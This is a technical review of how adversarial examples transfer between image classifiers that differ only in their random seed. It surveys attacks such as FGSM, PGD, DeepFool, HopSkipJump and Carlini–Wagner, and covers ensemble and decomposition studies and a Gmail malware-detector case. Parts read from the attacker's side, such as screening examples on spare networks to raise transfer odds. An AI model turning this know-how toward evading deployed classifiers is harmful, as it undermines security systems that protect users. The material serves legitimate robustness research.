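# Independently trained classifiers and how far they share vulnerabilities

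## Adversarial examples, random seeds and how transfer is measured

Independent training means training a neural network more than once from scratch on the same data, with a different random seed each time. Nothing in the procedure deliberately makes the networks more alike or more different. They end up with different weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and roughly the same accuracy. It is less obvious how far their failures overlap. An input altered slightly to fool one may also fool another, and both may make the same mistakes on ordinary inputs. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that sells one image classifier to many customers. The company might train a separate copy for each, to stop a customer who works out an attack on their own copy from using it on anyone else's.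 An independently trained network then serves as the reference classifier, the baseline that any more elaborate method of blocking attacks has to beat.

### Classifiers, boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one class from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a score for every class and picking the highest. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) writes the scores for an input x as F₁(x), …, Fₘ(x) and the classifier as C(x) = argmax F_c(x), the class c with the largest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie, so inputs just on either side of it get different classes. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the decision boundary for such images is a surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions, where the training images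 are very thinly scattered.

An adversarial example lies close to a correctly classified input but on the other side of a decision boundary. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, give the usual definition: for a classifier f and a correctly classified input x, the altered input x′ = x + δ is adversarial when f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to any single pixel; under the ℓ2 norm, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The definition assumes that such a small change leaves the true class the same, so x′ does not need to be labelled separately. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of VGG-19, a well-known image network, which might correctly recognise a tiger cat but return "bus"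 after slight changes to the pixels.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used linear functions to explain why slight changes to an image can have such a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m. If every pixel shifts by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the score rises by εmn. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel moves by only ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

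### What a seed controls

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them on one small batch of examples after another to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Chance can also affect the order of the examples, the augmentation (random crops and similar changes to the training images), and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The computer generates all these random choices, including the starting weights, from a number called the seed.

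Studies that report "different seeds" do not all vary the same things. Katzir and Elovici changed only the starting weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used the seed to set the starting weights, the dropout masks and the selection of batches. Zhang and colleagues say their seeds set the order of the data and the details of the augmentation. These differences make the studies a little harder to compare, since two networks that share starting weights might stay more alike than two that do not.

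Katzir and Elovici attribute the position of a decision boundary to the data, the learning algorithm and luck. They suggest that luck matters because the labels determine the boundary only near the training examples. Where examples are few, the training signal is weak, and the boundary may keep much of the shape that the network's random starting weights gave it. Much of the input space is like this, since it is high-dimensional and the data cover it sparsely.

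### The attacks

An attack is a procedure for finding adversarial examples. A white-box attack has access to the network's weights and a black-box attack only to its outputs. With the weights in hand, an attacker can compute the input gradient, the direction in input space in which the loss rises fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step based on it:

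x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ the weights and y the true label. Each pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The iterated form of FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method, takes many smaller steps and after each one clips the image back to within ε of the original, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, explain in their review. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure begun from a random point inside the allowed region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat these methods as attempts at one problem, which is to find the allowed perturbation δ that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible.

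DeepFool, another white-box attack, treats the class boundaries around the image as if they were flat, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats this until the class changes. It then pushes the image a little further, for instance by lengthening the perturbation by 2%, to make sure it has crossed the boundary. The resulting changes are small. Wiyatno and colleagues cite a finding that they were about five times smaller than those of FGSM on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles).

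Hard-label attacks use only the predicted class. The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, which may be pure noise, and takes random steps along the boundary towards the original image, keeping only the steps that leave the image misclassified. HopSkipJump, designed by Chen and colleagues, needs fewer queries. It finds a point on the boundary by binary search, tries many tiny random steps from there, and uses the side on which each step lands to estimate the direction that leads away from the original class. It then moves in that direction, returns to the boundary at a point nearer the original, and repeats.

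DeepFool and the hard-label attacks are minimal-distance attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the source network, the one the attacker works on. FGSM, its iterated form and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which make the source as wrong as possible within the limit ε. This difference strongly affects whether an example also fools the target network, the one the attacker tries it on afterwards. If the source's boundary lies at distance 1 from the image along some direction and the target's lies at 1.2, a minimal-distance attack stops just past 1 and fails on the target. A fixed-budget attack that moves 3 units in the same direction fools both networks, even though their boundaries are the same as before.

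A researcher can also convert either type of attack into the other. Brendel and colleagues turned FGSM into a minimal-distance attack along a single direction by searching for the smallest ε that works. Conversely, an attacker can lengthen a minimal perturbation after finding it.

### Counting transfers

Zhang and colleagues define the measure that they call the replication rate and most others the transfer rate. Let B be the set of altered images that the source misclassifies and C the set that the target misclassifies. Then

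transfer rate = |B ∩ C| / |B|.

The transfer rate between two identical copies of a network is 100%. The rate includes only images on which the attack succeeds against the source network, so an attack with few successes can still have a high transfer rate. The rate from network 1 to network 2 may differ from the rate in the other direction.

This formula measures untargeted transfer, in which any wrong answer from the target counts. Targeted transfer, as Katzir and Elovici define it, requires the target to give the same wrong class as the source, so its rate can never be higher than the untargeted rate. A targeted attack is slightly different, because the attacker picks the wrong class in advance. The measured rate of targeted transfer can depend heavily on the denominator. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow linear classifier.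 The linear classifier gave the same wrong class as the deep network on 54.6% of the examples that fooled the deep network, and on 84.6% of those that fooled both. These figures imply that the linear classifier was wrong on about 65% of the examples that fooled the deep network.

Clean error, the rate at which a classifier errs on unmodified inputs, can also inflate the measured transfer rate. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, the source classifies 950 correctly, and an attack fools it on 900 of those. The target misclassifies 90 of the 900 altered images, so the transfer rate is 90/900, or 10%. But if the target had already misclassified the original versions of 36 of those 90 images, the attack did not cause those 36 errors. Excluding them lowers the rate to (90 − 36)/(900 − 36) = 54/864, or 6.25%, a drop of more than a third. If the target had instead misclassified 720 of the altered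 images, the same correction would only have lowered the rate from 80% to 79.2%. Clean error therefore distorts the measurement mainly when transfer is rare, which is the result that a method for blocking transfer is meant to produce.

Zhang and colleagues attacked only images that the source classified correctly, but they do not state that the target also had to classify them correctly. Katzir and Elovici count a transfer when the target's prediction changes between x and x′. In the invented case, their definition gives 54/900, or 6%, provided that the target keeps its wrong labels for the 36 images.

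### Two extreme hypotheses and the first results

At one extreme, the data and the architecture (the layout of the network's layers) would fix the boundary so firmly that every adversarial example would transfer to a retrained network, even those just past the source network's boundary. The transfer rate would then be close to 100% for every type of attack. At the other extreme, the retrained network would fail independently of the source. Its adversarial examples would lie in unrelated places, and an example made for the source would fool it no more often than random noise of the same size.

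Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their attack used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to approximate the smallest perturbation r that makes a network assign x + r to a chosen wrong class, where x is the original input. They reported that a relatively large fraction of the resulting examples also fooled networks trained from scratch with other numbers of layers, other regularisation or other starting weights, and networks trained on entirely different examples. They wrote that one would instead expect the exact form of a minimal perturbation to be "a random artifact" of the variation between training runs.

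The clearest figures come from MNIST. Szegedy and colleagues split its 60,000 training images in half and trained three small networks. Network A had two hidden layers of 100 units each and was trained on the first half. Network B was trained on the same half but had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. Network A′ had the same layers as A but was trained on the second half. For each network, they distorted the test images until it misclassified all of them, then gave these images to the other two. In a second round, they increased the standard deviation of the distortions from about 0.06 to 0.1, with pixel intensities ranging from 0 to 1.

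| Source → target | What the two share | Error of target, smallest distortion | Error of target, enlarged distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → A′ | layer sizes | 5.9% | 43% |
| A′ → A | layer sizes | 8.2% | 27% |
| A → B | training data | 26.2% | 98% |
| B → A | training data | 6.25% | 96% |
| B → A′ | neither | 5.1% | 22% |
| A′ → B | neither | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | – | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

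Because the source misclassified every distorted image, the target's error equals the transfer rate, but it includes the target's clean error. For A′ that clean error was 2.1%. If all of those mistakes persisted under distortion, the 5.9% in the first row falls to about 3.9% of the images A′ originally classified correctly, which is weak evidence of transfer on its own. The results for the enlarged distortions are much stronger evidence, since random noise of the same size hardly raised the error. Another experiment avoided clean error by distorting training images that both networks classified correctly. A network with two layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for one with two layers of 200, and 6.6% transferred in the opposite direction.

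When the distortions were enlarged, adversarial examples transferred far more between networks that shared training data than between networks that shared layer sizes. This pattern was not clear for the smallest distortions. None of the published tables compares two networks that differ only in their starting weights, so the only support for the 2013 claim about starting weights is the statement itself. A and A′ are the closest to such a pair, but they were trained on different images, and two networks that also shared training data should be more alike.

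Goodfellow and colleagues came close to the opposite extreme, proposing that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. They also called this a "reference classifier", but they did not mean an independently trained baseline. They tested a version of the independence hypothesis in which each network has its own quirks that would cancel out when averaged over many networks. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST, each with its own seed, and combined them into an ensemble. FGSM examples made against a single member gave the whole ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for examples made against all twelve at once. Quirks peculiar to one network could hardly explain such a high error rate. However, the attacked network was itself a member of the ensemble, and the perturbation size was ε = 0.25, a quarter of the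 distance from black to white for every pixel, so the experiment provides little evidence about examples that lie just past one network's boundary.

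## How often attacks carry over between networks that differ only in their seed

Minimal-distance attacks, which stop just past the source network's decision boundary, are the hardest test of whether retrained networks share weaknesses. Katzir and Elovici ran this test on networks that had the same architecture, training data and training algorithm and differed only in their random starting weights. They trained one convolutional network on MNIST as the source and 100 more as targets. They made 100 different adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images and tried all 100,000 on every target. A second experiment used CIFAR-10 and 101 separately trained VGG-19 networks, with 100 examples from each of 100 images.

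The attack was a custom, faster version of HopSkipJump that calculated the direction of the decision boundary from the source network's weights instead of estimating it.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean untargeted transfer | 8% | 36% |
| Mean targeted transfer | 2% | 23% |
| Standard deviation over all examples | 18 points | 45 points |
| Mean standard deviation among examples from one image | 2 points | 19 points |

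The standard deviations show how much the share of targets fooled varied between examples. On MNIST, that share depended almost entirely on the original image. Most images gave examples that fooled few or no targets, while a handful gave examples that fooled 80% or more of them. Making another example from the same image hardly changed the result. On CIFAR-10, the image still mattered most, but examples from the same image also differed noticeably in how many targets they fooled.

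A transfer rate also depends on how fragile the target is. Katzir and Elovici tried the MNIST examples on 100 random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees and work quite differently from neural networks. The mean transfer rate was 74%, against 8% for the retrained networks. A random forest is unlikely to have more in common with a neural network than the network's own retrained copy does, so the forests would probably be fooled by many small changes to an image, whichever network the changes were made for. The experiments did not include random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much of each rate comes from fragility alone.

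In their third experiment, Katzir and Elovici trained two VGG-19 source networks and attacked both with the same settings. For each matched pair of examples and each of 100 targets, they checked whether the two attacks had the same outcome. They did in 80% of untargeted comparisons and 82% of targeted ones. After Katzir and Elovici dropped the examples that had fooled no target from either source, agreement fell to 27% and 14%. They conclude that transfer depends heavily on the source's starting weights.

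Agreement falls to 27% partly because the second calculation removes most of the cases in which both attacks failed, which had counted as agreements. Suppose the remaining 27% are all cases in which both attacks succeeded. Then both succeeded in about 7% of all comparisons, exactly one in 20%, and neither in 73%. Each source would have a transfer rate of about 17%, and two unrelated sources with that rate would both succeed only 3% of the time. The two sources therefore had something in common, but an attacker could not treat them as interchangeable.

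### Cautious and persistent attackers

Katzir and Elovici argue that transfer is a much smaller threat to real systems than commonly believed, because nobody can predict whether a given example will fool a given target. They describe someone who alters their appearance to get past an airport's face recognition system. This attacker has one attempt and would not accept even a 20% chance of detection.

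Many attackers need only one success and can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an 8% chance of success, 20 attempts on different images give an 81% chance of at least one success, and 50 attempts give 98%. If each attempt has a 36% chance, ten attempts give nearly 99%. The images must be different because 100 adversarial examples made from one MNIST image tended to succeed or fail together. These figures also assume that the system does not block an attacker after repeated failures.

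*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack for sending malware through Gmail. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. If Magika mistakes the type, the file goes to a scanner not designed for it. Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, and changing 13 bytes fooled it in 90% of cases. The attack was this easy because Google had published the weights of the network that Gmail was running.

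Retraining Magika with a secret seed was not an adequate defence on its own. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks made on a network with one seed still transferred to a network with another, and that attacks made using more reference networks succeeded more often. The researchers then developed a stronger defence, which Gmail has adopted. An attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.

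Even a cautious attacker may be able to predict transfer better than Katzir and Elovici suggest. The attacker could train a spare network with another seed, try each example on it, and keep only those that fool it. How well this works depends on whether the same examples tend to fool many targets. Let p be the share of targets that a given example fools. The chance that an example fools two randomly chosen targets is the average of p², which equals the variance of p plus the square of its mean. For CIFAR-10, p has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so this chance is 0.45² + 0.36² ≈ 0.33. Dividing by 0.36 gives about a 92% chance that an example that fools one target also fools another.

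If the published mean and standard deviation are right, screening with one spare network would raise the transfer rate from 36% to about 92% on CIFAR-10 and from 8% to roughly 50% on MNIST. None of the experiments tested such screening directly. A 92% rate is still short of the certainty that the airport attacker wants, but an attacker could add more spare networks. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the target's architecture and training data, as Katzir and Elovici also assumed in these experiments.

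### Attacks that use the whole budget

Fixed-budget attacks transfer between retrained networks far more often than minimal-distance attacks do. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks from different seeds for each of several architectures. They made attacks on each network and tested them on the other nine, which gives 90 ordered source–target pairs per architecture. Besides PGD and DeepFool, they used the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for the smallest change that puts a wrong class ahead of the right one by a chosen margin κ. CW is a minimal-distance attack when κ = 0, but it has to go well past the decision boundary when κ = 30.

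The results below are for CIFAR-10 networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights. PGD could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the range from darkest to brightest. Only one of the two VGG11 networks uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers during training.

| Attack | Average ℓ2 length on ResNet18 | ResNet18 | VGG11 | VGG11 with batch normalisation |
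|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, κ = 0 | 0.18 | 3.9% | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 5.5% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| CW, κ = 30 | 0.99 | 82.9% | 95.1% | 86.8% |
| PGD | 1.41 | 89.9% | 58.6% | 83.0% |

The 89.9% rate for PGD on ResNet18 is an average of 8,166 transferred images out of the 9,085 that fooled the source network, not out of all 10,000 test images. Ravikumar and colleagues attacked only images that both networks classified correctly, so images the networks already misclassified do not inflate the rate. Their table has an error in the entry for the CW attack with κ = 30 on VGG11, which lists 8,055 images that fooled the source and 8,473 that transferred. The stated rate of 95.1% is correct if the two numbers have been swapped.

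Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that the starting weights have no significant effect on transfer, because the rate hardly varied between pairs. For PGD on ResNet18, its standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points. This shows that no seed was unusually easy or hard to attack from another, but not that changing the seed has no effect. An attack always transfers to an exact copy of its source, whereas retraining ResNet18 with a new seed stopped about 10% of the PGD examples and 96% of the CW examples with κ = 0.

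Larger networks also share many weaknesses. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues used PGD with the same budget of 8/255 on ImageNet photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes. For each pair of networks, they took the images that both classified correctly, attacked each network in turn, and measured the percentage of the attacked images that the other misclassified. Their similarity score is the natural logarithm of the average of the two percentages, so 4.6 means that every attack transferred.

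In a longer version of the work, Hwang, Chun and colleagues (2022) describe training 21 copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 16 copies of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, each from its own seed. They compared these with networks whose training also differed in other ways. The approximate percentages in the table come from reversing the logarithm. Because the scores are averages of logarithms, the ordinary average percentages could be somewhat higher.

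| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as learning rate and weight decay | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training recipe | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture (69 networks) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

Changing the training recipe lowered transfer much more than changing the seed, and changing the architecture lowered it further. The recipes included different augmentation, distillation from another network, and self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from images without labels. Some also used extra images, so the third row does not isolate the effect of the training method. The last row does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the 69 networks also had different seeds and often different settings. The order is still clear, so a company that wanted attacks on one of its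 copies to fail on the others would gain more from varying the recipe or the architecture than from varying the seed.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes networks harder to attack by generating new adversarial examples throughout training and teaching the network to classify them correctly. The original tests of this method with PGD, in 2017, included pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with the same design but different starting weights, again with a budget of 8/255.

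When two wide ResNets were trained in the ordinary way, PGD examples made on one reduced the other's accuracy from 95.2% to zero. When two networks of the same design were adversarially trained, accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 64.2%. The drop was similar for a narrower adversarially trained pair, from 79.4% to 57.7%.

Fewer attacks transfer between adversarially trained networks, mainly because fewer attacks work on them at all. A direct PGD attack lowered the wide network's accuracy by 37.3 percentage points, to 50.0%. Examples from a retrained copy of the network lowered it by 23.1 points, about 62% as much, while examples from a network with ordinary training lowered it by only 1.3 points. The two adversarially trained networks seem to share most of the weaknesses that remain, and an attacker needs another adversarially trained network to find them.

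*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports a similar pattern across different architectures, with adversarially trained source networks consistently producing more transferable attacks than ordinary ones. When one adversarially trained vision transformer attacked another, the target's accuracy dropped to about 12%. These networks differed in more than their seed. The CIFAR-10 twins show an exception to the pattern. Against a target with ordinary training, the adversarially trained source was by far the weaker one and left accuracy at 79.7%. Whether adversarial training makes a network a better source therefore seems to depend on the target.

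### Why the type of attack matters so much

The ResNet18 networks in *TREND* shared 4% of their adversarial examples under one attack and 90% under another. A simple model shows how both figures can be true of the same pair of networks. It assumes that each network is linear near the image, so its decision boundary is flat there.

Let f(x) be the source's margin at image x, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is zero at the boundary. If the length of its gradient is ‖∇f‖, the boundary lies at distance

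d_S = f(x) / ‖∇f‖.

The target has a margin g(x) and a boundary at distance d_T = g(x) / ‖∇g‖. Let θ be the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who takes a step of length ε in the direction that lowers the source's margin fastest moves straight towards the source's boundary. The same step lowers the target's margin by ε‖∇g‖ cos θ, so it covers a distance of only ε cos θ towards the target's boundary. It fools the target when

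ε cos θ ≥ d_T, or equivalently ε ≥ d_T / cos θ.

Suppose cos θ = 0.3 and both boundaries are at the same distance d. The step must then be at least d/0.3, or about 3.3 times the minimal distance, to fool the target. A minimal-distance attack that stops at 1.02d moves only 0.31d toward the target's boundary and fails, while a fixed-budget attack with ε = 4d moves 1.2d toward it and succeeds.

A cosine of 0.3 would be very unlikely by chance, because in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.02. Retrained networks can thus have much more in common than chance would produce and still resist nearly all minimal-distance attacks transferred between them. Measurements on MNIST also support partial agreement. The gradients of two ordinary networks with different starting weights were somewhat correlated at the same test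 image, but gradients at unrelated images were not. After adversarial training with FGSM, the correlation was much weaker and fewer attacks transferred.

The perturbation lengths in *TREND* fit this account reasonably well. On ResNet18, the PGD perturbations were on average about eight times as long as those of the CW attack with κ = 0. If the CW length is close to the minimal distance and both networks have boundaries at that distance, a cosine of about 0.13 would be enough for PGD to transfer. The required cosine is probably higher, because PGD works within an ℓ∞ budget and does not take the shortest ℓ2 route.

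Ravikumar and colleagues also attacked several pairs of networks at 20 different budgets. The number of transferred images rose with the budget and then levelled off, as expected if more images pass the required distance. The curves for different pairs crossed, so one pair may share more examples than another at one budget and fewer at a different budget.

Longer perturbations do not necessarily transfer much more often, however. DeepFool's perturbations were more than twice as long as those of the CW attack with κ = 0, but their transfer rate on ResNet18 was only 5.5%, compared with 3.9% for CW. Both attacks stop just past the source network's decision boundary. If DeepFool takes a less direct route there, some of its extra length runs parallel to that boundary and may not bring the image any closer to the target network's boundary.

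The model also helps explain why transfer can be much easier in one direction than the other. The angle θ is the same both ways, but the distances may differ. Ravikumar and colleagues compared ResNet18 networks trained with SGD and with Adam, another common method of adjusting weights. Under the CW attack with κ = 30, 88.3% of examples transferred from SGD networks to Adam networks, but only 14.9% transferred in the other direction. The researchers suggest that mixing the two kinds of network would make an ensemble more diverse.

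Most of this difference may come from the attack. The perturbations made on Adam networks had an average length of 0.27, against 0.99 for those made on SGD networks. The scores of Adam networks probably change faster as the image moves, so the attack reaches a margin of 30 after a much shorter step. Under PGD, which uses a fixed budget, the asymmetry on ResNet18 was small and reversed, with transfer rates of 91.6% from SGD to Adam and 95.3% from Adam to SGD. On VGG11 with batch normalisation, some asymmetry remained even under PGD, at 62.1% and 50.4%, so the training method may also have an effect.

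### Two different results for HopSkipJump

The type of attack doesn't explain every disagreement between experiments. Zhang and colleagues measured a transfer rate of 5.8% for HopSkipJump between independently trained VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10. Katzir and Elovici measured 36% with a version of the same attack on the same architecture and data.

Differences in counting do not explain the gap between 5.8% and 36%. Errors on clean inputs may have inflated the 5.8% but hardly affected the 36%, so removing them would widen the gap.

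The length of the perturbations is a more promising explanation. HopSkipJump finds its first boundary point on the straight line between the original image and one of another class. An accurate target must also change its prediction somewhere on that line. If the two networks come from the same training procedure, both are equally likely to change first, so about half of these early points should also fool the target. Further rounds of the attack bring the image closer to the original and fit it more tightly to the source's boundary, which should reduce transfer to a few per cent. A run that stops early could therefore give any transfer rate between these two.

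Katzir and Elovici also needed 100 different examples from each image, which cannot all lie at the nearest point of the boundary. They do not report how long their perturbations were. But their version of the attack gave only 8% on MNIST, so early stopping would have to affect CIFAR-10 much more than MNIST.

Training details could matter as much. In *TREND*, DeepFool's transfer rate between CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seed was 15.8% for VGG11 trained with SGD, 2.2% for VGG11 trained with Adam, and 1.5% when the Adam networks also had batch normalisation. These choices changed the rate about tenfold, while the two HopSkipJump results differed sixfold. The seeds in the two studies also controlled different things, which may have made the networks of Zhang and colleagues less alike.

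Finally, the 36% may not be typical, since it comes from a single source network and 100 images. Katzir and Elovici's third experiment used two new sources with the same architecture and data, and the calculation from their agreement figures implies an average of at most about 17%. Even with only 100 images, chance in which ones were chosen is unlikely to account for a difference this large. Either the source network or some detail of the attack must have mattered more than the description of the experiments suggests.

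## Separating the shared part of an attack from the part specific to one network

Retrained networks share some adversarial examples but not others, so a single perturbation may exploit two kinds of weakness, one due to the data or the architecture and the other due to the random seed. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, studied how transfer depends on a network's architecture, capacity and accuracy, and on the smoothness of its loss. They also suggested that each perturbation has one component due to the random starting weights and another due to the data, and that mainly the second transfers. He, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, pointed out that this suggestion came without evidence and set out to test it.

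### Splitting a perturbation in two

He and colleagues trained copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each test image they proceeded as follows:

1. They attacked the first network with ten steps of iterated FGSM, which gave the original perturbation Δx.
2. They attacked the average of nine retrained copies. The quirks of the nine should largely cancel out, so the resulting perturbation s should reflect what the networks have in common. This is the shared part.
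3. They subtracted from Δx the portion that points along s. The remainder, n = Δx − (Δx · s / ‖s‖²) s, is the seed-specific part.
4. They tried all three perturbations on the first network and on five further copies that had played no role in the earlier steps.

The table gives the fooling ratio, the share of 2,000 test images whose predicted class changed. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the three budgets correspond to about 1.3/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

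| Perturbation | ε = 0.01, first network | ε = 0.01, unseen copies | ε = 0.03, first network | ε = 0.03, unseen copies | ε = 0.06, first network | ε = 0.06, unseen copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 14.4% | 68.3% | 46.7% | 81.2% | 73.6% |
| Shared part | 25.1% | 22.2% | 63.7% | 59.5% | 81.1% | 85.8% |
| Seed-specific part | 26.6% | 6.2% | 60.2% | 20.3% | 77.7% | 40.0% |

At ε = 0.03, the seed-specific part was nearly as effective as the shared part on the first network but only about a third as effective on the unseen copies. Results were similar for DenseNet121, another convolutional network. The seed-specific part fooled the first network on 64.9% of images and the unseen copies on 29.6%, while the shared part fooled them on 64.3% and 66.6%, respectively.

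Dividing the fooling ratio on unseen copies by the fooling ratio on the first network gives an upper limit on the transfer rate. For the original perturbation on ResNet18, that limit is 37% at the smallest budget, 68% at the middle one and 91% at the largest. The 91% limit is close to the 90% that Ravikumar and colleagues measured for PGD on the same architecture at almost the same budget.

### The geometry of the split

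He and colleagues also report that, at ε = 0.03, the original perturbation is roughly 1.319 times a unit vector in the seed-specific direction plus 0.386 times a unit vector in the shared direction. The two directions are at right angles, so the perturbation's length is √(1.319² + 0.386²) ≈ 1.374. The shared part is therefore 0.386/1.374, or about 28%, as long as the whole perturbation, and accounts for about 8% of its squared length. The seed-specific part is 96% as long as the whole.

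Removing this small shared part cut the fooling ratio on unseen copies by more than half, from 46.7% to 20.3%, but on the first network only from 68.3% to 60.2%. Most of the original perturbation was thus of little use against other copies. (The 59.5% for the shared part comes from a separate attack that spends its whole budget on the shared direction.)

The 28% is also the cosine of the angle between the original perturbation and the shared direction. It is close to the 0.3 assumed in the earlier model of transfer between two retrained networks, but the comparison is loose because the 0.3 was for the gradients of two single networks.

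An ordinary attack puts far more weight on the seed-specific part than necessary, and a different mixture of the two parts makes a better attack. He and colleagues combined the parts in several proportions, then changed every pixel by the full amount the budget allowed. The original perturbation, treated in the same way, fooled the first network on 69.8% of images and the unseen copies on 51.0%. Equal amounts of the two parts also fooled the first network on 69.8%, but fooled the unseen copies on 56.4%. With twice as much of the shared part as of the seed-specific part, the figures were 68.5% and 65.2%.

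The split is imperfect, partly because nine networks are too few for their quirks to cancel. Suppose that every network's perturbation has length 1 and consists of a common piece of length c and a private piece, and that the private pieces of different networks are at right angles. In the average of k perturbations, the common piece keeps its length while the private pieces shrink to √((1 − c²)/k). The cosine between one network's perturbation and the average of nine others is then

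c² / √(c² + (1 − c²)/9).

Setting this equal to 0.28 gives c ≈ 0.37, so the true shared part might have about 14% of the squared length instead of 8%. The estimated shared direction would have a cosine of only about 0.76 with the true one. This calculation is rough because He and colleagues attacked an average of networks instead of averaging nine separate attacks. They treat the two methods as equivalent, which is not exact because neither the loss nor the sign step in FGSM is linear.

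The paper's tests also show that using more networks improves the separation. The seed-specific part fooled unseen copies on 29.2% of images when three networks were used, compared with 20.3% when ten were used. The right angle between the parts is an assumption too. Subtracting 1.2 times the projection, which leaves the parts no longer at right angles, separated them slightly better than subtracting it once. For the standard method, that test gives 52.7% on the first network and 16.6% on the nine copies, while the main results give 60.2% and 19.8%, so differences of a few points mean little.

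The short training is a larger source of uncertainty. To save computing time, He and colleagues trained every network for only ten epochs (passes through the training data). Longer training could change the balance between shared and seed-specific weaknesses, but we can't tell from their results in which direction.

### Architecture and data

The shared part comes from copies of one architecture, so it may include weaknesses peculiar to that architecture. He and colleagues used four architectures to split it further into a data part and an architecture part. They first attacked four copies of one architecture to find its shared part. Starting from that perturbation, they attacked four copies of each of the other three architectures to find the data part. They then subtracted from the shared part its projection onto the data part, which left the architecture part. The table shows how often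 the architecture and data parts fooled copies that had not been used to find them.

| Source architecture | Architecture part, same architecture | Architecture part, other architectures | Data part, same architecture | Data part, other architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 36.9% | 30.3% | 54.8% | 60.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 43.1% | 26.0% | 57.2% | 55.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 44.8% | 26.2% | 59.5% | 58.3% |
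| SENet18 | 38.6% | 29.8% | 54.8% | 63.8% |

The architecture part always worked better on its own architecture, but the difference was small for ResNet18 and SENet18, probably because SENet18 is a modified ResNet. The architecture part was also still partly specific to particular seeds. For ResNet18, it fooled the four copies used to make it on 52.4% of images, but fresh copies on only 36.9%. The "data" part may partly reflect architecture too, because all four designs are convolutional networks and could share weaknesses for that reason.

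### Attacks made on several retrained networks

An attacker can use the second step of this method by itself, training several classifiers and looking for a perturbation that fools them all. In the tests with three, five and ten networks, the shared part fooled unseen copies on 51.9%, 55.2% and 59.5% of images, compared with about 46% for a perturbation made on one network. It fooled the copies used to make it on about 62% of images in every test. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar networks shrank from ten percentage points to two as the number of networks rose from three to ten.

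A classifier's accuracy behaves in the same way. A classifier trained on too few images does well on those and badly on new ones, and an attack made on too few networks does well on those and badly on others. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turn this analogy into a theorem by swapping the roles of data and networks. Let P(x) be the average loss of an altered image x over all the networks that training could produce, and E(x) its average loss over the N networks that the attacker has. The attacker finds the image x that maximises E, whereas the best possible attack x* maximises P. The shortfall is

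P(x*) − P(x) = [P(x*) − E(x*)] + [E(x*) − E(x)] + [E(x) − P(x)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because x maximises E. The shortfall is therefore at most twice the largest gap between P and E. Yao and colleagues prove a bound on this gap that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, with a penalty if the attacker's networks depend on one another. Once the training data are fixed, networks trained with separate random seeds are independent draws, so the penalty does not apply. A company that simply retrains its classifier is therefore a convenient target.

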